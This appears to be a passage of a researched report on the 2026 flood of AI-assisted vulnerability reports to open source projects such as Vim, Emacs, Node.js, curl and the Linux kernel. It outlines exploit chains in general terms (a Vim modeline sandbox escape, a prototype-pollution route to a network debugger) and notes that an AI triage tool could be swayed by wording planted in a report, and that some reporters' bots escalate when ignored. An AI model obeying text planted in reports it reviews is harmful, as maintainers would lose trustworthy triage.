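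On 2 April, someone filed a report marked "[SECURITY]" on Vim's public bug tracker. It claimed that the fix for an earlier vulnerability was incomplete because code in several places could still mishandle extremely large sizes. In the discussion, *Incomplete fix for CVE-2026-28421* (2026), one participant answered that the input would have to be impractically large, though the fix was simple. Brabandt wrote, "Those are bugs," and added that the reporter had ignored the project's security policy and would be blocked next time. The report seems to have described real bugs, but it still annoyed the maintainer who answered it. Whether the reporter used AI is unknown.

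He had just handled a much better report. On 28 March, Hung Nguyen of Calif had asked Claude Code to look for a flaw in Vim. Nguyen's whole prompt, which Calif published in *MAD Bugs*, was two short sentences. He wrote that he had heard of an unknown flaw that runs code when you open a file, and told Claude to find it. The rumour was apparently invented for the purpose. Claude Code found a flaw within two minutes, CSO Online reported, and then worked out how an attacker could use it.

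The flaw concerns modelines, which are lines in a text file that change Vim's settings for that file, such as the tab width. Since the file may come from a stranger, Vim limits what a modeline can do. Some settings accept small pieces of code in Vim's scripting language, and a modeline may use those settings only if the user has turned on a separate permission. In 2025 Vim's developers added a sidebar with a setting of this kind but forgot to mark the setting as needing that permission. Two older settings that work the same way had the mark.

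Vim's second defence was to run the injected script in a restricted mode called a sandbox. But one of the functions available to the script didn't check whether it was running in the sandbox, so the script could use it to make a command run later, outside the sandbox and with all the user's permissions. Brabandt (2026), in *Vim tabpanel modeline escape affects Vim < 9.2.0272*, rated the flaw high because the victim only had to open a file and Vim reads modelines by default.

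Both mistakes are omissions that someone can spot by comparing new code with the older code near it. A language model can make that comparison quickly, which helps to explain the two minutes. Fuzzing, the usual automatic method, feeds a program random input until it crashes. It would probably have missed the Vim flaw, because Vim ran its code as written and didn't crash.

The case is weaker evidence about AI in general than the short prompt makes it seem. Nguyen hunts bugs for a living and chose a narrow, promising target by asking about what happens when a file is opened. Calif was also promoting a month of AI-discovered bugs that began with this one, and it has not said how many similar prompts found nothing.

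### Which CVE, which patch and whose discovery

Nguyen reported the flaw on 29 March and Brabandt released a fix the next morning. The fix is number 9.2.0272, as the title of the code change shows (Brabandt, 2026, *patch 9.2.0272*), but accounts disagree about the number. The confusion began with the GitHub advisory, which at first listed versions before 9.2.0172 as affected. Vijay (2026), in *GHSA-2gmj-rpqf-pxvh mentions a wider range of affected versions*, quoted that number on 31 March in a complaint that versions from before the sidebar existed weren't affected. Brabandt updated the advisory the same day.

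By then the wrong version number had spread. It appears in Nguyen's (2026) detailed write-up, *vim vs emacs vs Claude*, although Calif's blog post has the right one. VPNCentral's *Claude reportedly found zero-day RCE bugs in Vim and GNU Emacs* told readers to upgrade to 9.2.0172 or later. Anyone who did so but stopped at one of the hundred patches before the fix would have remained exposed.

Vim isn't a CNA, so Brabandt asks GitHub for CVE identifiers. When he requested one for this flaw, GitHub's support staff replied after about ten hours that it already had one. On 2 April, Brabandt asked a public security mailing list whether he had done something wrong, and Chen (2026), replying in the same thread, suggested that the identifier was CVE-2026-34714. OSV's *CVE-2026-34714* (2026) confirms the match. MITRE, the organisation that runs the CVE programme, had assigned the number on 30 March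 at somebody else's request. The entry gives the flaw a score of 9.2 (critical), whereas Vim gave it 8.2. The higher score is based on the victim not having to do anything, which is hard to reconcile with the victim having to open a file. The glibc maintainers issue their own identifiers, so this mix-up over the number could hardly have happened there.

In his advisory, Brabandt thanks Koda Reef for finding the flaw and for providing a detailed analysis, steps to reproduce it and suggested fixes, but he doesn't mention Calif. Most likely, Reef and Calif found the same flaw within days of each other, and Reef's report came first or was more complete. If so, Vim was getting duplicate reports, as curl and the Linux kernel were.

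A second modeline flaw followed almost at once. Vim (2026) credited it to two other finders, "dfwjj x" and Avishay Matayev, and fixed it in patch 9.2.0276. GitHub assigned it a separate identifier, according to GCVE's *CVE-2026-34982* (2026). The flaw is easy to confuse with Calif's because the causes are almost the same. In this one, a different function failed to check whether it was in the sandbox.

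### Why Emacs has no advisory for a similar finding

After the success with Vim, Calif's staff joked that they would switch to Emacs, its old rival text editor. Nguyen gave Claude a similar prompt about Emacs, and Claude found a way to run an attacker's code there too.

When someone opens a file, Emacs automatically runs Git, a program that tracks changes to code, to check whether it manages the folder. Git then reads a settings file in a hidden subfolder, and those settings can make it start another program. Someone who unpacks a stranger's archive and opens an innocent-looking text file in it could therefore run the stranger's program. CSO Online dates the weakness to 2018.

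Nguyen reported it on 28 March. Two days later, by Nguyen's account, the Emacs maintainers declined to address it and attributed it to Git. Their argument is fair, because Git obeys settings from an untrusted folder, and researchers had shown by 2022 that this behaviour also endangered other editors and command-line tools. A fix in Git would protect all of them, not just Emacs.

But Emacs users who open a text file haven't asked to run Git. Nguyen proposed that Emacs switch off the dangerous setting each time it calls Git, and confirmed that a change of a few lines blocked the attack. The change wouldn't have stopped anyone from fixing Git too, so Nguyen seems to have the better case on this point, unless the change broke something that the maintainers knew about and Nguyen didn't.

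Vim's maintainers fixed the first modeline flaw as a serious one, though they could have made a similar excuse. In the mailing-list thread about the flaw, Wheeler (2026) quoted Vim's manual, which warns of "a small risk" from modelines and advises users to disable them before editing untrusted text. By Stenberg's rough test for curl, that warning might have been reason enough to reject the report. The maintainers may have treated the flaw as serious because the manual's example of the danger is a prank with line lengths, which is much less serious than letting a stranger run commands.

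### What the totals leave out

An advisory count depends heavily on the maintainers' decisions, as Vim and Emacs show. The same person used the same tool on the same day to find a way of running code when someone opens a file in each editor. The Vim flaw has an advisory, a CVE and a critical score, but the Emacs flaw had no CVE when CSO Online reported it on 1 April and isn't counted in any total of Emacs vulnerabilities.

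The number of accepted flaws also doesn't show how many reports came in. If glibc confirmed reports at about the rate that curl did in April, its 28 advisories would imply around 180 reports. If it confirmed half of them, there were 56, and if it confirmed one in twenty, there were 560. The advisories are consistent with a flood of good reports, a flood of mostly bad ones, or a modest number of excellent ones. They support the glibc maintainer's agreement with Stenberg only in showing that people were finding more real vulnerabilities.

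Vim's total for the year is less certain, because GitHub gives advisories random identifiers and the latest one doesn't reveal how many came before it. At least four Vim vulnerabilities have become public in 2026: the one behind the disputed report of 2 April, the two modeline flaws, and one in netrw, Vim's file browser, that could let a maliciously named file run commands. Red Hat thanks Aisle's researchers in the record for the netrw flaw, which GCVE (2026) dates to 19 August. A minimum of four isn't enough to tell whether 2026 was busier than 2025.

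A rise in Vim's count wouldn't necessarily point to AI either, because paying for bug reports can also raise it. In autumn 2021, well before today's AI tools, three Vim CVEs appeared at once. According to a discussion preserved by Linux From Scratch, all three came from huntr.dev, a site that paid people both to report and to fix security bugs. Alan Coopersmith, an experienced reader of such reports who took part in the discussion, considered the CVEs doubtful because he couldn't see what security boundary the bugs crossed in normal use.

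Advisories also rarely name the tool behind a discovery. glibc's format has a field for who reported a flaw but none for how they found it. Ubuntu's *USN-8005-1*, which covers two of glibc's first flaws of 2026, credits both to Igor Morgenstern and names no tool. Brabandt also thanked people without naming any software. Calif wanted publicity, so it disclosed that Claude had found the sidebar flaw in Vim. Counting only the advisories that mention AI would therefore miss most of its use, but attributing the whole increase to AI would ignore people who still find flaws by reading code.

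## What Node.js reported: more real flaws among many rejected reports

Someone from Node.js backed Stenberg in the April thread, and the project's releases since then show that people were finding more real vulnerabilities in its code. But Node.js maintainers have never described the reports as warmly as he did. As late as August, one of them wrote that triage mostly meant explaining to an AI why its finding wasn't a vulnerability.

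### The winter reports and the Signal rule

Node.js used to receive six or seven security reports a month. It received more than 30 between 15 December and 15 January, compared with three in the same weeks a year earlier, according to the OpenJS Foundation's *AI is stress-testing open source security. It’s time to step up*. The reports came when the volunteers who triage them are most likely to be away.

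It is unclear how many of the 30 reports were valid. In *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026), Node.js said it had received 30 reports and complained of low quality in general. The OpenJS Foundation (2026) called all 30 invalid in its review of the quarter. The project's wording is safer, because the foundation's leaves little room for even one valid report in a month.

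Node.js responded by requiring a Signal score of at least 1.0 from people who report through HackerOne. NodeSource, a Node.js services company, explained in *Understanding Node.js' New Signal Requirement for Security Reports* that Signal is a reporter's average reputation per report. A valid report raises the average, and one that the project closes as spam or not applicable lowers it. Newcomers, who have no average yet, could at first still send a limited number of reports. On 19 February Node.js withdrew that exception and told them to contact the security team on the foundation's Slack instead.

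The number of reports rose anyway. In its review of the second quarter, the OpenJS Foundation (2026) wrote that reports jumped 4.6-fold in February, when AI agents that scan code came into use, and that Node.js received 65 in March. That is almost a fifth of the 352 it received in the two years to the end of March. The foundation didn't explain what it was comparing February with. February's total was about 30 if the baseline was the usual six or seven reports a month, or nearly 70 if it was the two-year average of about 15 a month.

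Marco Ippolito, who triages Node.js reports in his spare time, wrote on 10 March that the score requirement had helped, but not enough (*The AI Security Slop Problem*, 2026, published by his employer, HeroDevs). Signal measures the reporter's past record, not the current report, so someone with a good record can point an AI tool at Node.js and send everything it finds.

Ippolito still described most of the reports he saw as slop, although his detailed example came from Hibernate, a Java library he handles at work. Several people had reported that an attacker could edit one of its configuration files, but an attacker could do that only after taking over the server. He expected triage to take longer as the reports became more convincing.

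Ulises Gascón, who coordinates vulnerability reports for the foundation's projects, was more positive that spring, and his account is much closer to Stenberg's. He wrote in *Newsletter #012* that most AI-written reports had until recently been easy to filter out, but that they were starting to reveal real vulnerabilities, often the same one repeatedly until somebody fixed it.

### The end of the bounty

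Node.js also had to stop paying for vulnerability reports, though it kept receiving them. Since 2016 the money had come from the Internet Bug Bounty, a pool of donations on HackerOne. When the pool paused, Node.js had no budget of its own to replace it, according to its *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*.

In September the OpenJS Foundation announced a new fund, aimed first at Node.js, to which each partner will contribute at least $100,000 a year. Half the money will go to people who find vulnerabilities and half to maintainers who fix them and prepare releases. Previously, the finder got 80% of each award and the project 20%, according to Node.js's HackerOne policy. The new split makes sense now that there are many findings and too few people to fix them. The fund might also bring back reporters who send anything in the hope of being paid.

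### What the project fixed

Node.js publishes its security fixes in batches. A normal batch used to cover six or seven vulnerabilities, and every batch in 2026 has been larger.

| Node.js security release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| 13 January | 8 |
| 24 March | 9 |
| 18 June | 12 |
| 29 July | 11 |
| 21 October | 10 |
| 11 November | 16 |

That makes 66 so far, and Node.js' *Wednesday, December 9, 2026 Security Releases* (2026) announces another batch with at least one high-severity flaw.

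Sources give different figures for June. The foundation's review gives 18 vulnerabilities for that release in its summary and 13 in a heading, then uses both numbers in the same paragraph. Node.js' advisory, *Thursday, June 18, 2026 Security Releases* (2026), lists 12, of which two are high severity, six medium and four low. It also lists six updates to components that Node.js includes from other projects, so 18 may be the sum of the two lists, but there is no obvious explanation for the 13.

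October's batch included the most alarming flaw. *Node.js sounds the alarm* (Okunytė, 2026) reported ten vulnerabilities and called one of them critical in its headline. That flaw was in the code that unpacks Brotli, a compression format for web traffic, and could let an attacker run code on a server remotely. The industry quickly nicknamed it node2shell, according to *Newsletter #017* (Gascón, 2026).

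Matteo Collina, a long-standing Node.js developer, and Rafael Gonzaga, who prepares the security releases, wrote 21 of the 23 fixes in the June advisory and in Node.js' *Wednesday, July 29, 2026 Security Releases* (2026). Until June, Gonzaga was also effectively the only person using the software that automates those releases. Both men also triage incoming reports, so the time they spend on rejected reports probably leaves them less time for fixes.

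### The foundation's other projects

The OpenJS Foundation is the CNA for dozens of JavaScript projects, and its totals have risen much more steeply. It published three CVEs in the second half of 2025 and 49 in the first half of 2026. It published 34 in September alone, even though the CNA closed on the 17th for a three-week break modelled on curl's. By 12 November the year's total was 177, according to the foundation's announcement that Node.js would now issue its CVEs through the foundation too. Until then Node.js had obtained its CVEs elsewhere, so at most 16 of the 177 can be for Node.js itself. Another 45 are for undici, the component that Node.js uses to make web requests.

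The comparison with 2025 exaggerates the change, because the CNA was new that year and some projects began using it only later; undici joined in March 2026. But the count went from 49 CVEs in six months to 34 in one month after the CNA had already been running for a year, so a slow start can't explain that increase.

The foundation attributes its rising totals to "heavy triage more than a wave of new bugs". This wording is odd, because the foundation says it counts only valid vulnerabilities that a project has already fixed, and triage can't create those. It may mean that the flaws are old and AI tools are finding them faster, which would fit what curl and glibc have found in their own code.

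It also reports that volunteers for Express, a framework for building web servers, and Lodash, a collection of helper functions, reject 70 to 90% of the reports they receive. Both projects are separate from Node.js, with their own maintainers and threat models, and nobody seems to have published an equivalent figure for Node.js itself.

The OpenJS Foundation (2026) still described many AI-assisted reports as "low signal" when it announced the September break. Gascón wrote afterwards that slightly fewer reports than usual had arrived during the three weeks and that there had been no emergencies.

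### Collina's week

On 9 August Collina described his share of the triage in *Triaging the AI Horde* (2026), an issue of his newsletter Adventures in Nodeland. He gets 20 to 40 reports a week. AI wrote almost all of them, and the team usually receives three to five duplicates as well. Some come from competent people using AI for research, and others seem to come from bots with no human involved. If he doesn't answer, the reporter or the reporter's AI often escalates until he does.

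At the rate Collina gave, Node.js would have received 420 to 840 reports in the about 21 weeks between the June and November releases. It fixed 37 vulnerabilities in that time, which suggests that it accepts roughly 4 to 9% of reports. The true share is higher if some of his reports concerned other projects, such as the web framework Fastify, and lower if his colleagues handled many that he never saw.

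He spends most of his effort explaining that the behaviour in a report lies outside the threat model. Reports of prototype pollution are a common example. Nearly every object in a JavaScript program inherits from a shared parent object. If the program reads a property that an object lacks, JavaScript looks for it in the parent. Anyone who can write to the parent can therefore plant values that turn up throughout the program.

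Collina gives a condensed example in *No, We Can't Harden Node.js Against Prototype Pollution* (2026). An application has already let an attacker plant two settings in the shared parent. The application then calls execSync, a Node.js function that runs another program, to print the word "hi". Because the application supplies no settings of its own, execSync picks up the planted ones. One makes execSync start a second copy of Node.js to run the command. The other makes that copy open its debugger to the network, where the attacker can use it to run any code. The reporter asks the Node.js maintainers to make execSync ignore inherited settings.

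Node.js rejects the report even though everything in it is true. Under the threat model in Node.js' *Security*, Node.js does not trust data that reaches it over the network, so a malformed web request that crashes a server is a vulnerability. It does trust the operating system, the code that it runs and the input that this code passes to it. In Collina's example, the attacker got in because the application allowed writing to the shared parent, so the vulnerability is in the application. *Security* also lists prototype pollution among its examples of non-vulnerabilities.

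Collina also argues that the requested fix would achieve nothing. An attacker who can't use execSync can use fetch, which reads its settings in the same way, or any of the many functions in third-party libraries. Researchers have catalogued eleven such openings in Node.js core alone.

He is right that no patch to Node.js can make a polluted program safe. A few patches might still be worthwhile, since an attacker who can only alter a web request does less harm than one who can start programs. But they would improve Node.js rather than fix a vulnerability in it, and a volunteer has to read and answer the report either way.

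Other cases are less clear, even to the maintainers. The June release fixed a low-severity flaw, CVE-2026-48931, in which Node.js could accept a server's response before sending the request. Collina wrote the fix, then published an article arguing that the flaw should never have had a CVE. The project's policy is also to request private reports of any function that makes it easy for programmers to write insecure applications, although the project doesn't consider such functions vulnerabilities and may not issue a CVE. People who follow this policy can therefore add to the number of reports that Node.js doesn't accept as vulnerabilities.

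### Are the reports worse than curl's?

Judging by the numbers, the projects seem to differ less than their maintainers' descriptions suggest. In April, curl confirmed 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities and turned down about 85%, which is within the range for Express and Lodash. The confirmed rate estimated from Collina's figures is lower, but the estimate is too rough to show that Node.js receives worse reports.

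Much of the disagreement probably comes from how the maintainers define a valid report. Stenberg counts a report as good if it leads him to a real bug, while the foundation tends to divide reports into vulnerabilities and invalid ones. Yet in February, when the Node.js security lead proposed handling reports in public, he or she observed that most of them described bugs worth fixing, even though they weren't vulnerabilities under the threat model. The same could be said of the reports curl receives.

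Node.js has also narrowed its definition of a vulnerability. The older version of its policy counted any way of using untrusted data to make the software unavailable. A newer version sets ten conditions for memory leaks, and a leak must meet all of them to count. Memory leaks are faults that make a program use more and more memory until it fails. For example, the attack must use far fewer of the attacker's resources than the server's, and restarting the program periodically must not be a reasonable remedy. An AI tool can show that memory grows, but several of the conditions depend on how people run their servers.

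The software matters too, because Node.js exists to run code, and that code may open files and start other programs. A model looking for ways to make Node.js do something dangerous will find many things it does by design. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts projects for running software on many servers, describes the same problem in other software. Its *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) gives the example of a program that already needs full administrator rights. Reporting that the program can perform privileged actions reveals no vulnerability, but the team may need hours or days to evaluate the report.

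Adding a security feature can turn ordinary behaviour into a vulnerability. Node.js has an optional Permission Model, which lets users forbid a program to read certain files or use the network. If a program can write to a file that the model should block, that is a vulnerability, even though the same write would be ordinary behaviour with the model turned off. Nine of the 32 vulnerabilities fixed in March, June and July were ways around the Permission Model, so some of the increase in real flaws comes from people testing the restrictions of a relatively new feature.

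It is harder to tell whether Node.js also gets more invented reports than curl. In March, Ippolito complained of fabricated attacks, whereas Collina's complaints in his two summer articles were mostly about true findings that didn't matter. This is roughly the change Stenberg described, though Collina was less pleased with it. Node.js could settle the question by publishing how many of its rejected reports led to a bug fix, as curl has done.

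### Using AI to sort the reports

Node.js has made triage a little easier by requiring reporters to supply reproducers in JavaScript. It used to accept other languages, such as Python, and maintainers sometimes had to translate a script before they could test the claim. But the team is turning to AI to cope with the volume of reports.

In *feat*, a code change proposed on 22 May, Gonzaga, posting as RafaelGSS (2026), described a tool that fetches reports from HackerOne after a person has triaged them. For each report, the tool tells a language model to read the threat model and the documentation, then judge whether the report is valid and its severity is right. The language model must cite the passages it relied on and state its confidence from 0 to 100. It also gets the team's decisions on similar cases as context, not binding precedent. The tool gives little weight to its automatic keyword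 checks because reporters choose the words in their reports. But the language model still reads those words, so a cleverly written report might sway it.

This tool can't close a report by itself, and its Node.js documentation describes the output as an aid that a person still has to review. By June, Gonzaga had built it into the software for preparing releases, where a mistake would most likely delay a fix or prompt another look at the report.

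A second project, a classifier that Beth Griggs is developing with support from IBM, carries more risk because it rates reports before anyone has read them. If it gives a real vulnerability a low rating, the report could wait at the bottom of the queue with the flaw unfixed. Ippolito called the need for such filters a defeat. He worried that a newcomer with a genuine finding would be screened out by the Signal rule or the language model and give up.

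Collina already works with an AI agent every week. The agent pulls in a report, and he challenges its conclusions until it can write a long explanation for the reporter's AI. More rarely, he ends up convinced that the vulnerability is real. He says he used to be too trusting and suffered for it, so he now prefers to push back too hard. That saves him time, but language models often change their answers when a user keeps objecting, so he could cause the agent to drop a correct finding. He also pays much closer attention once he realises that a person wrote the report, so he is more likely to miss a real flaw if a bot reports it.

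No one appears to have published an error rate for the Node.js tools. Elastic, which makes search and security software, has tested a similar agent on 764 reports whose outcome it already knew. According to Elastic (2026), the agent agreed with the company's engineers 85% of the time. But at a project with curl's confirmed rate in April, a program that rejected every report would agree with the maintainers about as often. The share of real vulnerabilities that the agent dismissed would be a more useful figure.

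At a meeting of Node.js developers on 1 October, Gonzaga led a session on a less ambitious plan. It would give triagers a lasting record of earlier cases, so they wouldn't have to work out the background to each report again. A person would make every decision.

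## Other projects and the explanations for the change

Stenberg and the Node.js maintainers disagree about how good the reports are, but they agree that far more arrived in 2026. The end of curl's bounty would be an obvious explanation if only curl had seen this increase, but if projects that never paid for reports saw it too, there must be another cause.

### The Linux kernel's security list

The best figures from outside curl come from the Linux kernel. People who think they have found a vulnerability in the kernel email a list, where a group of developers reads each report and forwards it to whoever maintains the faulty code. Tarreau, the HAProxy developer who replied to Stenberg's post, follows that list, and Willison (2026) quoted his figures. About two years earlier, the list received two or three reports a week. That rose to about ten a week over the following year, an increase Tarreau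 attributed entirely to slop. From the start of 2026, the list received five to ten reports a day, with the most on Tuesdays and Fridays.

The team was receiving five to ten reports a day, or 35 to 70 a week, at least eleven times the rate of two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers to handle them. Each day, the team also received reports of the same bug from two people using slightly different tools, which Tarreau said had never happened before.

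As at curl, many of the correct reports described ordinary bugs. By May the kernel's documentation stated that most bugs sent to the security team were of this kind, and that the people reporting them didn't know the kernel's threat model.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, another senior kernel maintainer, remembers a more sudden change. In an interview at the end of March, which Willison (2026) also quoted, he said that the slop of earlier months had been "kind of funny" and hadn't worried the team. Then "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." He said that all open source projects were now getting real reports made with AI. He can't have known this about every project, but according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman Says AI Tools Now Useful, Finding Real Bugs* (2026), he based it on frequent informal talks between the security teams of major projects.

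The Linux kernel has many more developers than curl, and in some ways it coped better. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, told a conference in May that the last two kernel releases had contained about 20% more code changes than usual, and he described AI-found bugs as "short-term pain" with long-term benefits, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds on How AI is Impacting the Hunt for Linux Kernel*. But on 17 May he had called the security list "almost entirely unmanageable", as Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) reported. The people on it were spending their time forwarding reports and telling senders that somebody had fixed the bug a week or a month before. Having more people to write fixes doesn't help much if the same few people have to read every report first.

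### Stenberg's poll

In April Stenberg asked on Mastodon, a social network, whether other open source projects were seeing the same trend, and then published a list of 28 projects that were. The list includes curl itself, glibc, the Linux kernel, HAProxy, Firefox, Git, Python and Ruby, but not Vim or Node.js.

The list is good evidence that the trend was broad. curl and glibc are written in C, but Django is written in Python, Prometheus mostly in Go and Sequoia PGP in Rust, which suggests that AI tools were not just good at finding C's memory mistakes. The projects also range from Firefox, which has a company behind it, to Vikunja, a to-do list application.

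Stenberg's poll can't establish what share of projects experienced the trend, because that would require knowing how many maintainers read the question and how many of them would have answered no. If maintainers of 100 projects read it and the 27 besides curl were the only ones affected, the share was 27%. If maintainers of 1,000 projects read it, the share could have been under 3%, or it could have been nearly all of them, with most maintainers too busy to reply. The projects listed were ones whose maintainers follow Stenberg, who had been writing about security reports for a year, and his question made clear what answer he expected. They were therefore not a random selection of projects that happened to see the question, as he suggested, though he also called the poll "totally unscientific".

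The LinkedIn thread has the same weakness, and it overlaps with the poll. glibc appears in both, and Tarreau, who replied in the thread, works on two of the projects in the poll. Counting the thread and the poll as separate confirmations would therefore count some people twice.

Two other projects provide some support. A maintainer of systemd, which starts and manages services on most Linux systems, wrote in March that the quality of AI-assisted reports had "skyrocketed" late in 2025, though many described real bugs that weren't security problems. In June wolfSSL, an encryption library on Stenberg's list, released a version with many security fixes. The project had struggled with what Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, called the same avalanche.

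### Projects that saw no change

Projects that escaped the flood are hard to find, because maintainers who receive few reports have little reason to write about it. The clearest examples are from 2025. When curl was about to end its bounty, HackerOne compared it with other open source projects that paid for reports. According to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (Stenberg, 2026), reports to curl had risen sharply over four quarters, while those to Ruby, Node.js and Rails had stayed flat or declined slightly.

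Two of those three projects later saw a surge in reports. It began at Node.js in mid-December, and someone from Ruby confirmed the trend to Stenberg in April. Rails isn't on Stenberg's list, but that may only be because nobody there saw the question.

Other accounts agree about the volume but not about the quality. Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* (2026) was still describing a "firehose of low-quality reports" in mid-May. However, it relied heavily on Torvalds, whose main complaint was about duplicates, and duplicate reports can be accurate. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (2026), from the open source security foundation OpenSSF, is closer to Stenberg's view and describes the flood as mostly slop "initially".

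### Better tools

Stenberg attributes the change to better tools, and curl's experience in 2025 supports him. On 11 August of that year, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to search for flaws, reported a vulnerability that curl confirmed. In *A new breed of analyzers*, Stenberg called it the first report to curl that seemed to have used AI to identify a security problem accurately. Three months earlier, he had complained that curl had received no such reports.

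Joshua Rogers, who had worked in security for 15 years, got in touch in mid-September after spending several months trying out AI code scanners. He rated one called ZeroPath highest. According to Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*, he hesitated to report anything to curl because Stenberg was known for publicly shaming people who sent slop. His first report described a real fault in code for logging in to file servers with Kerberos, an authentication system. The fault would have become a CVE if another bug hadn't stopped that code from working at all. Apparently nobody had noticed the other bug, so the team deleted the feature.

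Stenberg then asked for the scanner's whole list, including the findings that Rogers hadn't checked. It contained more than 200 possible problems and led to about 50 fixes. Some of the rest were false alarms, and many were too minor to fix. Rogers later sent two more lists, with 47 and 158 findings, and Stanislav Fort of Aisle sent about 20.

This is close to a fair test of the tools. curl's developers already ran several conventional code analysers and had fixed every warning they produced, yet ZeroPath found dozens of faults in the same code. Rogers chose the tool and knew how to use it, but his skill can't account for all of the difference, because he passed on results he hadn't checked.

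Stenberg thought the new scanners found so much partly because they read all of the code. Most conventional analysers examine a program as built for one system with one set of options, and curl has far too many combinations for anyone to build them all. The AI scanners read the code without building it, and they can also compare it with its comments and with the rules of the protocols it implements. For example, in TFTP, a simple file-transfer protocol, a program should keep exchanging data with the address that first answered it. curl accepted data from any address, so another machine could have inserted its own content into a transfer. The code looked normal, and finding the missing check required knowledge of TFTP.

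But slop kept arriving throughout that autumn. Good tools existed, but most people who wrote to curl either didn't have them or didn't know how to use them. Rogers usually checked his results by hand and with other AI models before he reported them. "A good tool in the hands of a competent person is a powerful combination," Stenberg said at the time.

By March the person using the tool seems to have mattered less. Kroah-Hartman gave an AI tool what he called "a really stupid prompt", which anyone could have written, and got back 60 problems in kernel code, each with a proposed fix. An expert still had to judge the results. According to PC Gamer's *Linux kernel maintainer says AI has suddenly become useful for devs*, Kroah-Hartman found that two-thirds of the fixes were right and that the others still pointed to a more or less real problem.

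Stenberg himself underestimated how fast the tools were improving. In *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026*, he wrote that the leading AI analysers seemed to have found most of what they could in curl. He expected things to return slowly to normal, as they had after curl adopted conventional analysers 15 years earlier and fuzzing 10 years earlier. A week later he set one of curl's AI analysers to its most thorough level, and it listed almost a hundred issues, of which he guessed 80 to 90% were accurate (*[Daniel's week] March 20, 2026*). Only about a quarter of Rogers's first list had led to fixes. The team clearly wasted less time on the second list, but the two figures aren't quite comparable, since an accurate issue may not be worth fixing. The deeper scan might also have found more even if the tool hadn't improved.

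Better tools would also explain why slop disappeared just as good reports multiplied. Someone who forwards an AI tool's findings unread will send slop if the tool is weak and an accurate report if it is strong, so the reports could have improved without reporters becoming more careful.

### More people looking

Kroah-Hartman wasn't sure that tools fully explained the change. He guessed that "a lot more tools got a lot better" or that people had started looking, and added, "I honestly don't know."

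The duplicates are the strongest evidence that more people were looking, because a duplicate requires at least two people searching the same code. The chance of duplicates rises quickly with the number of searchers, since ten people form 45 possible pairs and a hundred form 4,950. People who use similar models also tend to find similar faults. According to the kernel's new documentation, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day.

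Many of the people searching for flaws also seem to have been new to the work. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of OpenSSF, told Axios in March that many people who reported flaws couldn't answer maintainers' questions about them. He estimated that a popular project would normally get two or three reports a week, while some were now getting hundreds at once (Axios, *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software*, 2026). Newcomers also send most of curl's reports, according to Stenberg's *Do excellent vulnerability reports* (2026), but they may always have been the majority.

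Publishing fixes for vulnerabilities now also prompts people to look for more. Stenberg described "an army of AI-using researchers" who take each new set of curl vulnerabilities and ask their models to find similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes.

Shifts in attention explain the short-term ups and downs better than the tools do. curl had few reports in the first half of August, when the tools were surely no worse than in June. People were not losing interest everywhere, since Stenberg noted that the flood had not really slowed in July at other projects whose security teams he belongs to. In late April, curl went several days without a report. In *[Daniel's week] April 24, 2026*, Stenberg wondered whether there might be some truth to the jokes blaming AI companies' higher prices. Price could well matter, because many people search with models that may cost more to run than users pay. But the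 pause was short, and nobody seems to have compared prices with the number of reports.

However, an increase in the number of people looking for bugs can't explain why the reports improved. In 2025, when many people were searching with poor tools, the number of reports curl received more than doubled and the share confirmed fell below 5%. If the only change in 2026 had been that even more people were searching, the team would have received more slop.

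A more demanding version of the argument is that a few companies with a lot of money had started looking for bugs. Hanno Böck, who has long experience with software vulnerabilities and says he is biased towards news of AI failures, took this view at first. When Anthropic and Mozilla announced AI-found bugs in Firefox, he thought he could have found plenty too with unlimited funds and a team of top security people. He changed his mind when similar reports appeared in one project after another. In a March thread (hanno, 2026), he wrote that he was "running out of reasons" to doubt that AI tools had become very good at finding vulnerabilities. This is a good argument, because a large budget can explain many bugs found in one program, but it would have to be enormous to explain the same thing at dozens of projects in a few months, including some little-known ones.

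Torvalds combined the two explanations in May when he said that over the previous six months AI tools "actually got good enough for a lot of people". He was talking about kernel development in general, but his remark is probably also the best short explanation of the security reports. The tools became good enough for ordinary programmers to find real bugs with them, and many then tried.

The dates fit a gradual uptake of AI tools, with reporters turning to some projects before others, better than they fit the release of one remarkable product. The systemd maintainer noticed the improvement late in 2025 and Tarreau at the start of 2026, while Kroah-Hartman's switch came around the end of February and Stenberg's in March. These dates are spread over several months, but they are recollections, and people tend to notice a change only when it becomes a burden.

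If the tools are mainly uncovering old bugs, the reports should eventually slow down, as Tarreau hoped. On 31 March, in *Significant raise of reports*, rgmoore (2026) quoted Tarreau's suspicion that people were now reporting bugs faster than programmers wrote them, so the reports might be clearing a long backlog. Eight months later, the reports to curl gave little sign that the backlog was running out.

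### Money and HackerOne

Before the reports improved, Stenberg blamed the slop on money. curl paid from $500 for a low-severity vulnerability up to $10,000 for a critical one. According to Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, he told an audience in February that this was why reporters labelled everything critical. He hoped that ending the bounty would drive away the people who made things up but keep the good researchers, who had found 87 vulnerabilities for a total of about $101,000.

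Rogers agreed with him. He told Elektroniktidningen (*cURL removes bug bounties*, 2026) that a reward that would buy lunch in Sweden can be a large sum in a poorer country, so people there may try for even a small chance of payment. Rogers didn't expect curl to lose many serious bug finders, because anyone able to find a critical flaw in curl would care more about the fame than the reward.

HackerOne's comparison counts against this theory, because Ruby, Node.js and Rails also paid for vulnerabilities in 2025 and their reports didn't increase. Money may have been part of the reason for curl's trouble, but something else must have made curl a more popular target than other projects that paid.

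At the end of January, the curl team stopped paying for reports and moved them from HackerOne to GitHub. Making both changes at once made it harder to tell what effect each had. GitHub's system lacked features the team needed, such as a way to publish rejected reports, so the team returned to HackerOne at the end of February but still paid nothing.

| Period in 2026 | Bounty | Where people sent reports | Reports | Quality |
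|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 January | Yes | HackerOne | 20, or one every 19 hours | No vulnerabilities in a batch of seven, though some were real bugs |
| February | No | GitHub | 8 in just under a month | One confirmed vulnerability; some slop |
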